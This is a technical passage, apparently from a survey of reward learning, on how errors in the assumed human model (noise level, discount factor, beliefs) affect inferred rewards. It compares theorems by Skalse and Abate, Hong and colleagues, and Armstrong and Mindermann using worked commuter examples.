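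Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to states, whereas RLHF usually compares only the probabilities of actions. A driving policy that steers the wrong way once an hour takes nearly the same actions as a good one, but that error may leave the car off the road for the rest of the hour. They tested the penalty on states and actions in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. In each, the learned or hand-written reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty made the true return worse than the base policy's. With the penalty, the true return improved in every environment. The χ² version was less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty.

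To choose that strength, a developer needs a lower limit on r, just as early stopping needs an upper limit on θ. A learned reward that predicts the true reward well on the base policy's behaviour will have a high r, but checking this requires some measurement of the true reward. If the human model is wrong, testing the learned reward on more comparisons from the same people measures how well it predicts their answers, which may differ from how well it predicts what they want.

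## Wrong human models that still lead to the right reward

A learner can have a wrong model of people and still learn what they want. If the commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 but the learner assumes β = 1, it infers rewards twice as large as her real ones and still ranks all her options correctly. A learner that overlooks her false belief about free tables, however, wrongly concludes that she would rather have bread. In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless for each of the three standard models of behaviour, assuming unlimited data.

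### When an error counts as harmless

As before, f is the learner's human model, g is the way people really act, and the learner settles on some R̂ with f(R̂) = g(R⋆). Whether R̂ is good enough depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate treat two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies the same way.

For either standard, f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

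- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Whatever the person's true reward function is, every reward function that the learner could settle on is as good as the true one.
- Any behaviour that g can produce, f can produce too, for some reward function. The learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. The learner would get the right answer if its model were correct.
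- f and g differ for at least one reward function, since otherwise there is no error to be robust to.

In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate explain that the condition on how the learner would do with a correct model excludes cases where a learner with a wrong model succeeds only by luck. Suppose f predicts the same behaviour for people who love bread and people who hate it, but no real person ever behaves that way. This ambiguity never misleads the learner, but only because g happens to avoid that behaviour. If real people between them show every behaviour that f predicts, this can't happen, and the condition follows from the first two.

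### The composition lemma

Checking these conditions for every conceivable g would be hopeless. A short lemma makes it unnecessary. Suppose that f would give the right answer if it were correct. Then f is robust to a different model g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is a harmless transformation, meaning that t(R) is always equivalent to R. In other words, people may depart from the model as long as each of them acts as it predicts for someone with equivalent tastes.

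To prove that such a g is harmless, take any R̂ that fits the data. Then f(R̂) = g(R⋆) = f(t(R⋆)). Since f gives the same prediction for R̂ and t(R⋆), they are equivalent, and t(R⋆) is equivalent to R⋆, so R̂ is equivalent to R⋆. The behaviour is always possible under f, because g only produces behaviour that f predicts for some reward function.

For the other direction, suppose f is robust to g. Then for each R, some reward function t(R) explains the behaviour g(R) under f, so f(t(R)) = g(R). Robustness also implies that t(R) is equivalent to R, so t is harmless and g has the required form.

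The lemma turns a question about psychology into a calculation. One takes the harmless transformations, applies each of them first and f second, and the results are all the errors that f can survive. Skalse and Abate draw some further conclusions:

- If f and g can produce the same range of behaviour and f is robust to g, then g is robust to f. Someone who uses either model to interpret people of the other kind is safe.
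- A wrong model cannot extract what the behaviour does not contain. If two people with relevantly different tastes really do act alike, no f is robust to that g.
- A model survives no error at all if it predicts different behaviour for every pair of reward functions that are not equivalent and the same behaviour for every pair that are. If it predicts different behaviour for some equivalent pair, it survives at least one error, namely people who swap those two behaviours.

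So a model needs to be sensitive to something irrelevant in order to have room for error. (The longer article also has a sentence to the effect that less ambiguous models are less robust, but the lemma implies the reverse.)

### Boltzmann-rational learners

This example considers only the commuter's choice at the junction, where walking on is worth 2.7 and buying bread is worth 2. The learner assumes β = 1, so it takes the log-odds of her choices as the difference in value. If she actually picks the better option 90% of the time, regardless of the difference in value, the log-odds are log 9, and the learner estimates the difference as 2.2 instead of 0.7. The estimate is far too large but has the right sign. If she instead has the false belief about free tables, she usually buys bread, and the learner gets her preference backwards.

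Skalse and Abate prove that this pattern is general. A Boltzmann-rational learner recovers the right optimal policies if and only if people take every action with positive probability and, in every state, the actions they take most often are exactly the optimal ones. This is because the learner gives the highest value to the actions people take most often. Their mistakes can otherwise take any form. For example, they may make more mistakes when tired, or choose among the inferior options by habit.

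With only two options and one decision, knowing the better option is enough to rank every policy, because a policy is a probability of walking on. With a third option, the two standards are no longer equivalent, since a learner can identify the best option and still rank some policies wrongly. Here the third option is to go straight home with nothing, which is worth 0. The table shows what a learner that assumes β = 1 infers from five different commuters with the same tastes. The learner sets the value of going straight home to 0.

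| How she chooses | Walks on | Buys bread | Goes straight home | Inferred values of walking on and bread | Best option correct | Whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 63.9% | 31.8% | 4.3% | 2.7 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2 | 79.9% | 19.7% | 0.4% | 5.4 and 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Best option 90% of the time, otherwise at random | 90% | 5% | 5% | 2.89 and 0 | Yes | No |
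| Better options more often, but not in Boltzmann proportions | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.64 and 1.61 | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1, but expects a table one night in four | 22.7% | 68.1% | 9.2% | 0.9 and 2 | No | No |

The commuter who errs at random leads the learner to think that she values bread no more than getting nothing. When the commuter chooses her three options 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, the learner ranks the options correctly but can still misrank policies that mix them. Walking on seven evenings in ten and going straight home on the others is worth 1.89 to her, less than bread every evening, but the learner values that policy at 1.85 and bread every evening at 1.61.

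To recover the whole ranking, a learner that models people as Boltzmann-rational can be wrong only about their β, which the papers call the temperature. This follows from the lemma because the transformations that preserve the ranking are potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling, and only scaling changes a Boltzmann-rational policy. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies every difference in Q⋆ by c, which has the same effect as replacing β with cβ.

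The theorem allows β to depend on the reward function, so people with stronger tastes may choose more carefully, but each person's β must be the same in every state. Suppose that the commuter first picks one of two trams, that the slower tram reduces her reward by 1, and that both reach the junction one step later. She is distracted at the tram stop, with β = 0.5, and attentive at the junction, with β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a loss of 0.5 from taking the slower tram. It correctly infers a loss of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 from buying bread. It still identifies the best choice at both places, but it wrongly ranks always buying bread as worse than always taking the slower tram.

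The result on optimal policies is reassuring for some kinds of human error but not others. It covers people who make careless mistakes, even in an odd pattern, but not people who usually choose the worse action in some situation, as the hyperbolic commuter and the commuter with false beliefs both do at the junction. The best action here means the best one for someone who will act optimally from then on, which is a demanding standard for people who know their own weaknesses.

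The theorem is stricter than a user needs because it requires the learner to find the exact set of optimal policies, when any one of them would do. The commuter doesn't care which door of the restaurant she uses. If she uses the front door 60% of the time, the learner infers a preference she doesn't have and wrongly leaves policies that use the side door out of the optimal set. But a program that always takes her through the front door is still optimal for her.

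### Maximal causal entropy learners

The result on rankings has the same form for the MCE model. If people really maximise return plus an entropy bonus, the only error a learner can make and still be sure of recovering the ranking is about α, the weight of the bonus. Doubling both the reward and α doubles the whole objective and changes no choices, so a learner that assumes twice the true α infers rewards twice as large, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

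For optimal policies, the lemma again gives an exact answer. People with reward function R must act like MCE people with some reward function that has the same optimal policies as R. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of such people.

An MCE learner can infer the wrong preference from a Boltzmann-rational person. Suppose bread is worth 2.5, so that walking on is still better by 0.2. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 walks on 55% of the time. Under the MCE model with α = 1, the choice of two doors adds 0.9 × log 2 = 0.62 to the appeal of walking on. Since her choices imply a total difference of only 0.2, the MCE learner infers that bread is better by 0.42. The reverse mistake is also possible. If bread is worth 3, an MCE commuter walks on 58% of the time because of the doors, and a Boltzmann-rational learner interprets this as a preference for the restaurant. Neither model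 can safely replace the other, even though they look similar and both describe someone who mostly does well.

Skalse and Abate rank the MCE model between the other two in robustness, although formally it is as robust as the Boltzmann-rational model. Both models leave the same ambiguity about the reward, so each harmless transformation yields a tolerable error for one exactly when it does for the other. The Boltzmann-rational model's advantage is that its tolerable errors have a simple description that many real people might plausibly fit much of the time.

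Other models of people should be similarly tolerant of a wrong noise level. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model's predictions change continuously with the reward function and don't depend on its scale, the model predicts the same behaviour for every reward function. Shrinking any reward function towards zero would leave the prediction unchanged, so by continuity that prediction must equal the one for a reward of zero. The predictions of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale for at least some reward functions, although scale doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

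The lemma also applies to comparisons. Suppose annotators compare fragments of behaviour by summing the rewards in each, adding a suitably discounted credit for how promising its final state is, and subtracting a credit for how promising its first state was. They are then judging by a reward function with potential shaping, so a learner that assumes they only sum the rewards still recovers the right ranking of policies.

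### Learners that assume optimality

The optimality model is not robust to any error under either standard. Skalse and Abate treat its data as the set of actions a person takes in each state and ignore how often she takes them, because how an optimal person breaks ties reveals nothing about her preferences.

At the junction with two options, there are three possible observations: she only walks on, she only buys bread, or she does both. There are also three possible sets of optimal choices, and the model matches each with one observation. Any departure from the model therefore leads to the wrong set of optimal choices. A commuter who walks on 67% of the time does both, so the model fits her behavior only with reward functions that make bread and the restaurant equally good. The general proof uses the same matching with more states and actions. In most environments the model cannot recover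 the full ranking even when it is correct, because there are finitely many observations and infinitely many rankings.

As with the doors, some of the errors the theorem counts are harmless. If an indifferent commuter always walks on, the learner wrongly infers that she dislikes bread, but the policy it computes is still optimal for her. A learner that assumes optimality will still compute an optimal policy for people who take only some of their optimal actions, but this is not guaranteed for people who make mistakes.

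*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites this theory, among other work, for the view that reward inference can be highly brittle when the human model is wrong. This is fair for the optimality model and for full rankings, but the results are considerably better for a Boltzmann-rational learner that only needs the optimal policies.

### The part of realizability that remains

These theorems drop the assumption that the human model is correct, but they keep another part of realizability, the assumption that some reward function in the learner's class explains the data perfectly.

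For a Boltzmann-rational learner that may use any reward function, this costs little. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and set

Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) and R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max over b of Q(S′, b) ].

Then Q is the optimal Q-function for R, and π is the Boltzmann-rational policy for R. The learner can therefore find a reward that explains any such person's behavior, however strange, so it never detects its mistakes. The exceptions are people who never take some action. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat those actions as merely rare, in which case the result on optimal policies should still hold.

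The requirement is more restrictive for comparisons. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, no reward function reproduces the annotators' preferences, so the equation f(R̂) = g(R⋆) has no solution. The learner still returns the closest reward function, but the theory of robustness does not describe that result. The theory also does not cover people whose choices depend on what they did the day before, because it represents behaviour as a policy based only on the current state.

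### Smaller classes of reward functions

Learners usually search a limited class of reward functions, such as those that are linear in some features. Skalse and Abate therefore restate the definition so that both the true and learned reward functions must come from that class. They conclude that the results barely change, and in particular that an error that is harmless for all reward functions remains harmless for any subset of them.

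The proof of this last claim has a gap, because it assumes that if some reward function explains the data, one in the smaller class does too. Suppose the learner considers only reward functions in which bread and dinner are each worth between 0 and 4 and nothing else has any reward. The commuter's true values, 2 and 4, are in the class. But if her β is 3 and the learner assumes 1, the learner would need values of 6 and 12 to explain her choices among the three options, and these are outside the class. The closest fit within the class values bread at 0.66 and dinner at 4. The learner then prefers tossing a coin between the restaurant and going straight home, worth 1.35 to the commuter, to buying bread every evening, worth 2, even though a wrong β was supposed to be the one error that leaves the ranking unchanged.

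The claim holds for a wrong β when the class contains every positive multiple of its members, as linear classes do unless their weights are limited. It is less secure for careless people in general. If someone picks the best action 90% of the time regardless of the stakes, often no reward function built from a handful of features will fit their choices.

A smaller class of reward functions can also make a harmful error harmless, by excluding those that the learner would have confused with the true one. If the class contains only one reward function, no human model can do any damage. Skalse and Abate also mention reward functions that reward only one transition, for which even a wrong discount factor does not change the optimal policies. But a smaller class helps less when the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality and has to recover the ranking. People whose reward functions are in the class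 must still choose like Boltzmann-rational people with some β, and only the behavior of everyone else becomes irrelevant.

These guarantees require the true reward function to be in the class. If it is in the class only with probability 95%, and the learner picks from the class whenever some reward function in it fits the data, robustness on the class gives a correct answer with probability at least 95%. Preferring some of the reward functions that fit over others, such as the simplest, does not change which errors are harmless, because robustness already requires all of them to be equivalent.

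## Whether a small error in the human model stays small in the reward

Most real errors in a human model are not harmless in the exact sense of the previous section, so developers will want to know whether a nearly correct human model at least leads to a nearly correct reward function. If it does, advances in psychology steadily improve reward learning, but otherwise psychologists could refine the model for decades without guaranteeing anything about the reward.

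Two groups have proved theorems that seem to conflict. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under reasonable conditions, the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild error in the human model can cause a very large one in the reward.

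### A small error in the worst possible place

Hong and colleagues study a learner that chooses the parameters θ of a reward function by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the human model as the KL divergence from the person's real policy to the predicted one, and the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

Their first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the reward when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour has a divergence of less than ε from the model, in every state and for every reward function, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

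Their example has a single decision. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), which is highest at a = θ. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. This describes her perfectly except when θ is below 0.001, in which case the numbers in a tiny interval around 0.99 are a billion times as attractive to her as the model predicts. If the learner sees her choose 0.99, it infers that θ is close to 1. Anyone who knew about the quirk would infer from the same choice that θ is below 0.001, so the learner is wrong by almost the entire range. If the interval has a width of 10⁻¹², the divergence between the person and the model is only 0.012, and a narrower interval can make it arbitrarily small.

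Hong and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions in the data. They also require only that each observed action be the most likely one, and the most likely action need not be typical when actions are continuous. Even if θ is below 0.001, the person in the example picks a number from the tiny interval only 0.06% of the time. A learner given thousands of her choices would detect that she picks low numbers more often than high ones.

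The theorem needs a small correction. It states that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. If the possible settings form an interval and the learner's estimate is its midpoint, the squared error is at most a quarter of that squared distance, so no larger bound can be guaranteed. The construction still works with a quarter in place of a half.

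### A bound that shrinks with the model's error

The positive theorem of Hong and colleagues needs a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an action must curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some constant c > 0 in every direction. Under this condition,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ D( p ‖ q_θ⋆ ) ],

where θ⋆ is the true parameter vector, θ̂ the inferred one, p the person's real policy and q_θ the policy that the model predicts for parameters θ. The average runs only over the states that the person visits, and the model has to be accurate only for her true reward function. A model that is badly wrong about other people or about situations she never meets pays no penalty.

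With unlimited data, the proof takes two lines. The learner minimises F(θ) = E[ D( p ‖ q_θ ) ], and strong log-concavity makes F curve upwards by at least c. Away from its minimum at θ̂, F must therefore rise at least as fast as a parabola:

(c/2) ‖θ⋆ − θ̂‖² ≤ F(θ⋆) − F(θ̂) ≤ F(θ⋆).

The published proof is longer and contains a mistake. It treats actions that the person chose under her true parameters as though she had chosen them under the inferred ones. The shorter argument avoids this step and requires log-concavity only of the learner's model, whereas Hong and colleagues also require it of the person.

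They apply the bound to two common biases, assuming that both the person and the model choose by the soft values of the MCE model. If the person has false beliefs about the transition function, the divergence is at most

2 |A| Rmax Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, Rmax limits the size of any reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and true probabilities of the next state. If she is short-sighted and discounts by γ⋆ when the learner assumes γ̂, it is at most

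2 |A| Rmax |γ̂ − γ⋆| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ⋆)).

Both limits go to zero as the bias does, but they are extremely loose. Suppose the commuter believes that the restaurant has a table with probability 0.74, when the true probability is 0.75. With two actions, rewards of up to 4 and γ = 0.9, the formula limits the divergence to 32. The actual divergence is about 0.00014, because her error changes the value of walking on by only 0.036. A standard calculation gives a much tighter limit. If the person and the model never disagree about the value of an action by more than d, the divergence between their choices is at most d²/2, which is 0.00065 here. Combined with the main bound, this limits the error in the reward parameters θ to d/√c, so halving d halves that limit.

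### One choice under a wrong discount factor

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 three steps later. He is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and discounts by a factor of 0.5 per step, so the later reward is worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 to him, and he takes the immediate one 62% of the time. The learner is given the immediate reward of 1 but uses a discount factor of 0.9. From his choices, it infers that the later reward is 0.5 / 0.9³ ≈ 0.69 rather than 4.

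A program that plans for him with a discount factor of 0.9 should wait, because the true far reward is then worth 2.92, but with the inferred reward it takes the 1. The inferred reward can also lead to the wrong choice by his own discount factor of 0.5. By that standard he was right not to wait, but if the wait falls to one step, the far reward is worth 2 to him, while the learner values it at 0.62 and still takes the 1.

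The next table varies his discount factor and keeps the learner's at 0.9.

| His discount factor | How often he takes the near reward | Inferred far reward | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12.8% | 4.00 | Far |
| 0.89 | 13.9% | 3.87 | Far |
| 0.80 | 26.0% | 2.81 | Far |
| 0.70 | 40.8% | 1.88 | Far |
| 0.60 | 53.4% | 1.19 | Near |
| 0.50 | 62.2% | 0.69 | Near |

Hong and colleagues describe this pattern. The inferred reward moves smoothly away from the truth, and the choice stays correct until his discount factor falls below about 0.63. If the learner considers far rewards between 0 and 5, its model is strongly log-concave with c = 0.033. For a discount factor of 0.89, the theorem limits the error in the far reward to 0.18, close to the actual error of 0.13. For 0.5, the limit is 6.4, which is larger than the whole range of rewards under consideration, so the theorem rules nothing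 out when the model is this wrong.

### When the smallest error is enough

Skalse and Abate measure the error in the reward with a STARC distance, scaled so that it is 0 for two reward functions that rank all policies alike and 1 for two that rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate first extend the lemma about harmless errors to show that a Boltzmann-rational or MCE learner stays within ε of the true reward exactly when people act as its model predicts for some reward function within ε of their own. For ε = 0.1, once the parts of the reward that do not affect the ranking are removed, the rest may change by up to 20% of its size.

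The condition is exact but hard to apply, so they examine three kinds of error separately. The first kind changes the person's policy by at most a small amount δ for every reward function. They prove that a human model tolerates all such errors if and only if it maps reward functions that are far apart to policies that are more than δ apart. The "only if" part has a simple proof. If two very different reward functions lead to nearly the same policy, people could follow the model except that those with the first reward function behave like those with the second, and vice versa. Their behaviour would be almost what the model predicts, but the learner would confuse two very different sets of preferences.

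No continuous human model passes this test, and both the Boltzmann-rational and the MCE model are continuous. If the restaurant is worth only 0.01 more to the commuter than bread, she walks on 50.25% of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, she walks on 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in her behaviour therefore makes the learner infer the opposite preference, and an even smaller change would be enough if the difference in value were smaller.

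*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that excluding reward functions close to zero, by requiring a fixed size for the whole list of rewards, does not help. Adding the same large potential shaping to both of the commuter's possible reward functions makes their entries large but leaves her behaviour and the tiny difference in her preferences unchanged.

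It does help to require that the stakes, measured after removing potential shaping and S′-redistribution, lie between a minimum and a maximum. By continuity, reward functions in such a class that are a given distance apart always lead to policies at least some minimum distance apart, so small enough changes in behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred reward. The maximum is necessary because people with enormous stakes almost never make mistakes, so their choices reveal little beyond which action is best. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer article that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely to represent someone's real preferences or to be inferred by a learner.

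Their theorem about discounting is harder to dismiss. It covers every human model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping, including all three standard models. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, such a model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's.

A tiny difference in discount factor can distort the reward without limit. Consider a person who can go straight to a destination or stop at a shop on the way. With a discount factor of 0.90, shaping with a potential of 1,000 at the shop adds 900 to the reward for arriving there and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving one step later. Someone who discounts by 0.90 values the later loss at 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so the two changes cancel and the shaping doesn't affect their behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.91, the later loss counts as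 910, which gives the stop a spurious reward of −10. A potential of a million would make it −10,000, and a negative potential would make the stop look attractive instead.

This can mislead a learner that assumes 0.90 in two ways, depending on which discount factor the program later uses to plan:

- If the program plans with 0.91, because that is how the person really discounts, the trouble comes from the learner's choice among reward functions. Any reward function that fits the data under its model still fits after adding the loan, and the data cannot stop the learner from picking one with a loan of any size.
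- If the program plans with 0.90, the trouble comes from differences between people. For someone who really discounts by 0.91, a loan of 910 against 1,000 is invisible. A person whose preferences include it acts exactly like one whose preferences do not, so the learner must give the same answer for both. But at 0.90 the stop is worth 10 more to one of them than to the other.

The theorem's figure of 0.5 comes from the same reasoning. Some pairs of people act alike but have true reward functions a distance of 1 apart, and no single answer can be closer than 0.5 to both.

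When the program plans with a discount factor of 0.91, the learner would have the same problem even if everyone discounted by 0.90 and its human model were perfect. This half of the theorem is therefore about partial identifiability. The wrong discount factor matters because it makes the ambiguity harmful.

The theorem about dynamics has the same form. If a person's beliefs about the transition function differ at all from what the learner assumes, even for a single action in a single state, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. Suppose the commuter who puts the chance of a table at 0.74 has 26 added to her reward for dinner and 74 subtracted from her reward for going home hungry. She behaves as before, because the changes cancel at her estimate (0.74 × 26 = 0.26 × 74). At the true probability of 0.75, they add 1 to the average reward. Multiplying both changes by −10 gives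 another spurious −10. Hong and colleagues' formula gives a limit proportional to the size of this same kind of error.

Skalse and Abate find the result on dynamics somewhat less surprising than the one on discounting. Researchers often choose a discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which one an agent used. For humans, Skalse and Abate cite many studies whose estimates vary fairly widely.

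### Where the disagreement lies

The two sets of theorems are compatible. Strong log-concavity implies that every change in the reward parameters changes the predicted behaviour. The loan changes the reward parameters but not the predicted behaviour, so the curvature in that direction is zero and no positive c exists. The bound of Hong and colleagues therefore does not apply to the reward classes in which Skalse and Abate find unlimited harm. The dispute is about which assumptions describe the learners that people build.

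Hong and colleagues assume that only one parameter vector fits the data best under the correct human model. They call this assumption rather strong, but treat ambiguity and misspecification as separate subjects. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption fails in most real cases. Their discounting theorem is a good argument against separating the two subjects, because it shows that a harmless ambiguity and a tiny error can combine to produce a large error.

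A learner can adopt a convention under which exactly one reward function of state and action fits a given policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this for the MCE model by fixing the average reward of some reference behaviour in every state, for example by giving the action "do nothing" a reward of zero. The paper proves that, if the data cover the reference behaviour well enough, the error in the recovered reward is at most a constant times the error in the estimated log-probabilities of the person's actions, plus the error in a second estimation step. Small errors in the estimated policy then cause small errors in the reward, except that log-probabilities are sensitive to errors about rare actions. If someone takes an action 0.2% of the time and the learner believes it is 0.1%, the divergence is only 0.0004, but the log-probability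 is off by 0.69.

The worked example with a near reward of 1 relied on such a convention, and if the 1 had been wrong, everything inferred from it would have been wrong too. The 2025 paper makes the point generally. When the human model is wrong, the convention still selects a single reward function, but it may not be the person's real one. The paper also notes that the choice of convention affects comparisons between policies only when the transition function or discount factor changes, which is when the loan causes errors.

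Skalse and Abate call the log-concavity condition opaque and object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether to expect it to hold. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. They report that many natural biases in their experiments satisfied the condition, but give a simple counterexample. In a small grid, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and it is the best action if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

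The difficulty in the counterexample is a general one. For a single choice between options whose values are linear in θ, the Boltzmann-rational model is always log-concave, though not always strongly. But when an action leads to further choices, its value is the maximum of several linear functions of θ. Such a maximum is convex, so the model may no longer be log-concave. In the grid, going up is equally attractive whether θ is 2 or 8. If other evidence only slightly favours 2, a small error in the human model can move the estimate from 2 to 8.

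The condition, as Hong and colleagues state it, is also stricter than their conclusion needs. It must hold in every state separately, but one choice between two such options can reveal only one combination of parameters, so the condition fails whenever there are two or more parameters to learn. The short proof needs only enough curvature on average over the states the person visits, which a variety of choices can provide. Hong and colleagues hope to find weaker conditions. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

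Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance between two rewards, like any Euclidean distance, can be small when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders and large when they rank them the same way. For example, assuming half the commuter's real β doubles the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues' measure would count this as a large error, although the mistake is harmless.

Hong and colleagues chose their measure because the program may use the reward in an environment that nobody knows in advance, and some environments amplify small disagreements. They conclude that performance cannot be bounded without knowing the new environment, and they name better distances as future work. But a bound is possible if a small change in θ makes only a small change in every reward. Their theorem then limits the error on every transition to some ε, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under any transition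 function.

That bound is on absolute loss, whereas STARC measures loss relative to what the person could have gained. This difference explains most of the dispute about small changes in behaviour. When the restaurant is worth 0.01 more than bread, a learner that reverses the preference makes the largest possible error on the STARC scale, but the commuter loses only 0.01. The theorems on discounting and dynamics matter under either measure, because a spurious reward of −10,000 is large on both.

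The theorems on discounting and dynamics require a reward class in which one can add potential shaping of any size. If potentials cannot exceed 10 in absolute value, the error is bounded. Shaping for a discount factor of 0.90 equals shaping for 0.91 plus an error of −0.01 × Φ(s′), so the error is at most 0.1 on each transition and can cause a regret of at most 2 × 0.1/0.09 ≈ 2.2. In such a class, the harm this ambiguity can cause shrinks with the gap between the discount factors, much as in the corollaries of Hong and colleagues. Their experiments use an even smaller class, since each infers only a single number.

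Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the class of reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but they note that the true reward function has to be in the class, which is not straightforward to ensure. A developer who restricts the class to protect against an error in the human model is therefore relying on the other part of realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true reward function.

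Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of reward functions is enough to make a human model fail, though they acknowledge that such a model might still work for most people. A learner that prefers small rewards would not wrongly infer a loan of 1,000, but it would miss a real one, such as that of someone who loves buying on credit and hates paying the bill. Hong and colleagues reject their own negative theorem as unrealistic on similar grounds, and their positive theorem describes the average over data sets rather than the worst one. Neither group proves how often large errors occur for a realistic distribution of people and reward functions.

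### Errors that amount to a slightly different reward

Villin and colleagues, whose learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, also prove that one kind of error remains small. They assume that the expert's behaviour, even if mistaken, is what the MCE model predicts for some reward function close to the true one. This covers an expert who slightly misunderstands the task, or whose choices are either more random or less random than in the learner's model.

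Villin and colleagues prove that when the learner assumes the wrong level of randomness, the expert's own loss grows at most with the square of the mismatch. Take the commuter's choice between 2.7 and 2, and suppose that the learner assumes β = 1. If her real β is 1.1, the loss is 0.0005. If it is 1.2, the loss is 0.0021, about four times as much. The growth is quadratic because the best policy maximizes a smooth objective, so a small change in the policy lowers the objective very little. A wrong β causes a loss here because the objective includes an entropy bonus, which makes one particular level of randomness best. If the objective were expected return alone, a wrong β would not affect the ranking of policies.

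The policy computed from the learned reward then has a loss of at most a constant times the sum of the error from limited demonstrations and the expert's own loss. More demonstrations reduce only the first term.

The condition for this to work resembles Skalse and Abate's exact condition, in that people must act as the model predicts for a nearby reward function. Villin and colleagues also require the same nearby reward function to explain the expert's behaviour in every available environment. A model with the wrong discount factor does not meet that requirement. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and watches someone whose factor is 0.5 will value the reward of 4 at 0.69 when it is three steps away and at 2.22 when it is one step away.

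## Learning the human model and the reward together

A wrong human model can spoil the inferred reward, so an obvious response is to learn the human model from the data as well. This can work when only a little is unknown. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an example in a 2017 essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, finishing gives her a reward R that the learner has to infer, and she relaxes until the last possible day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean she does not care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes all her behavior to noise, and its estimate of R returns roughly to its starting value. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting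 and infers its strength along with R, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

People depart from the standard models in many other ways. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who walks to a café that has already closed, and so seems to want a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting passwords, and so seems to want to reset them. When an attacked pilot hits back by reflex, a learner has to decide whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. A learner that allowed for all such behaviour would end up considering every possible mapping from rewards to behaviour.

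### Every reward fits every person

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this limiting case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the human model a planner, a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner knows π perfectly, so the result does not depend on limited data. They prove that, for any policy π, every reward function is part of some pair that explains π, because p can be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward.

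The hyperbolic commuter buys bread every evening, although dinner is worth twice as much to her. If she could also go straight home with nothing but still bought bread, at least five explanations would fit her behavior.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a program maximising this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is impatient | Discounts hyperbolically | Bread 2, dinner 4 | Takes her to the restaurant |
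| She is fully rational and wants exactly what she does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Buys bread |
| She has no preferences | Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| She is perfectly anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Anything except buy bread |
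| She is impatient and works against herself | Discounts hyperbolically after reversing the sign of every reward | Bread −2, dinner −4 | Sends her home with nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second, third and fourth pairs degenerate. Watching the commuter in other environments would not rule them out, because the same constructions fit whatever she does there. When the human model is fixed, though, observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity about the reward.

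A program that cannot rule out any reward function also has no safe policy. Following earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann note that every policy has at least half the maximum regret under some reward function. To see why, add a policy's regret under R to its regret under −R:

[max J − J(π)] + [J(π) − min J] = max J − min J.

One of the two terms must be at least half the total. The commuter's three options are worth 2.7, 2 and 0, so always buying bread has a regret of 0.7 if her tastes are as described and 2 if they are reversed.

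### Why simplicity does not settle it

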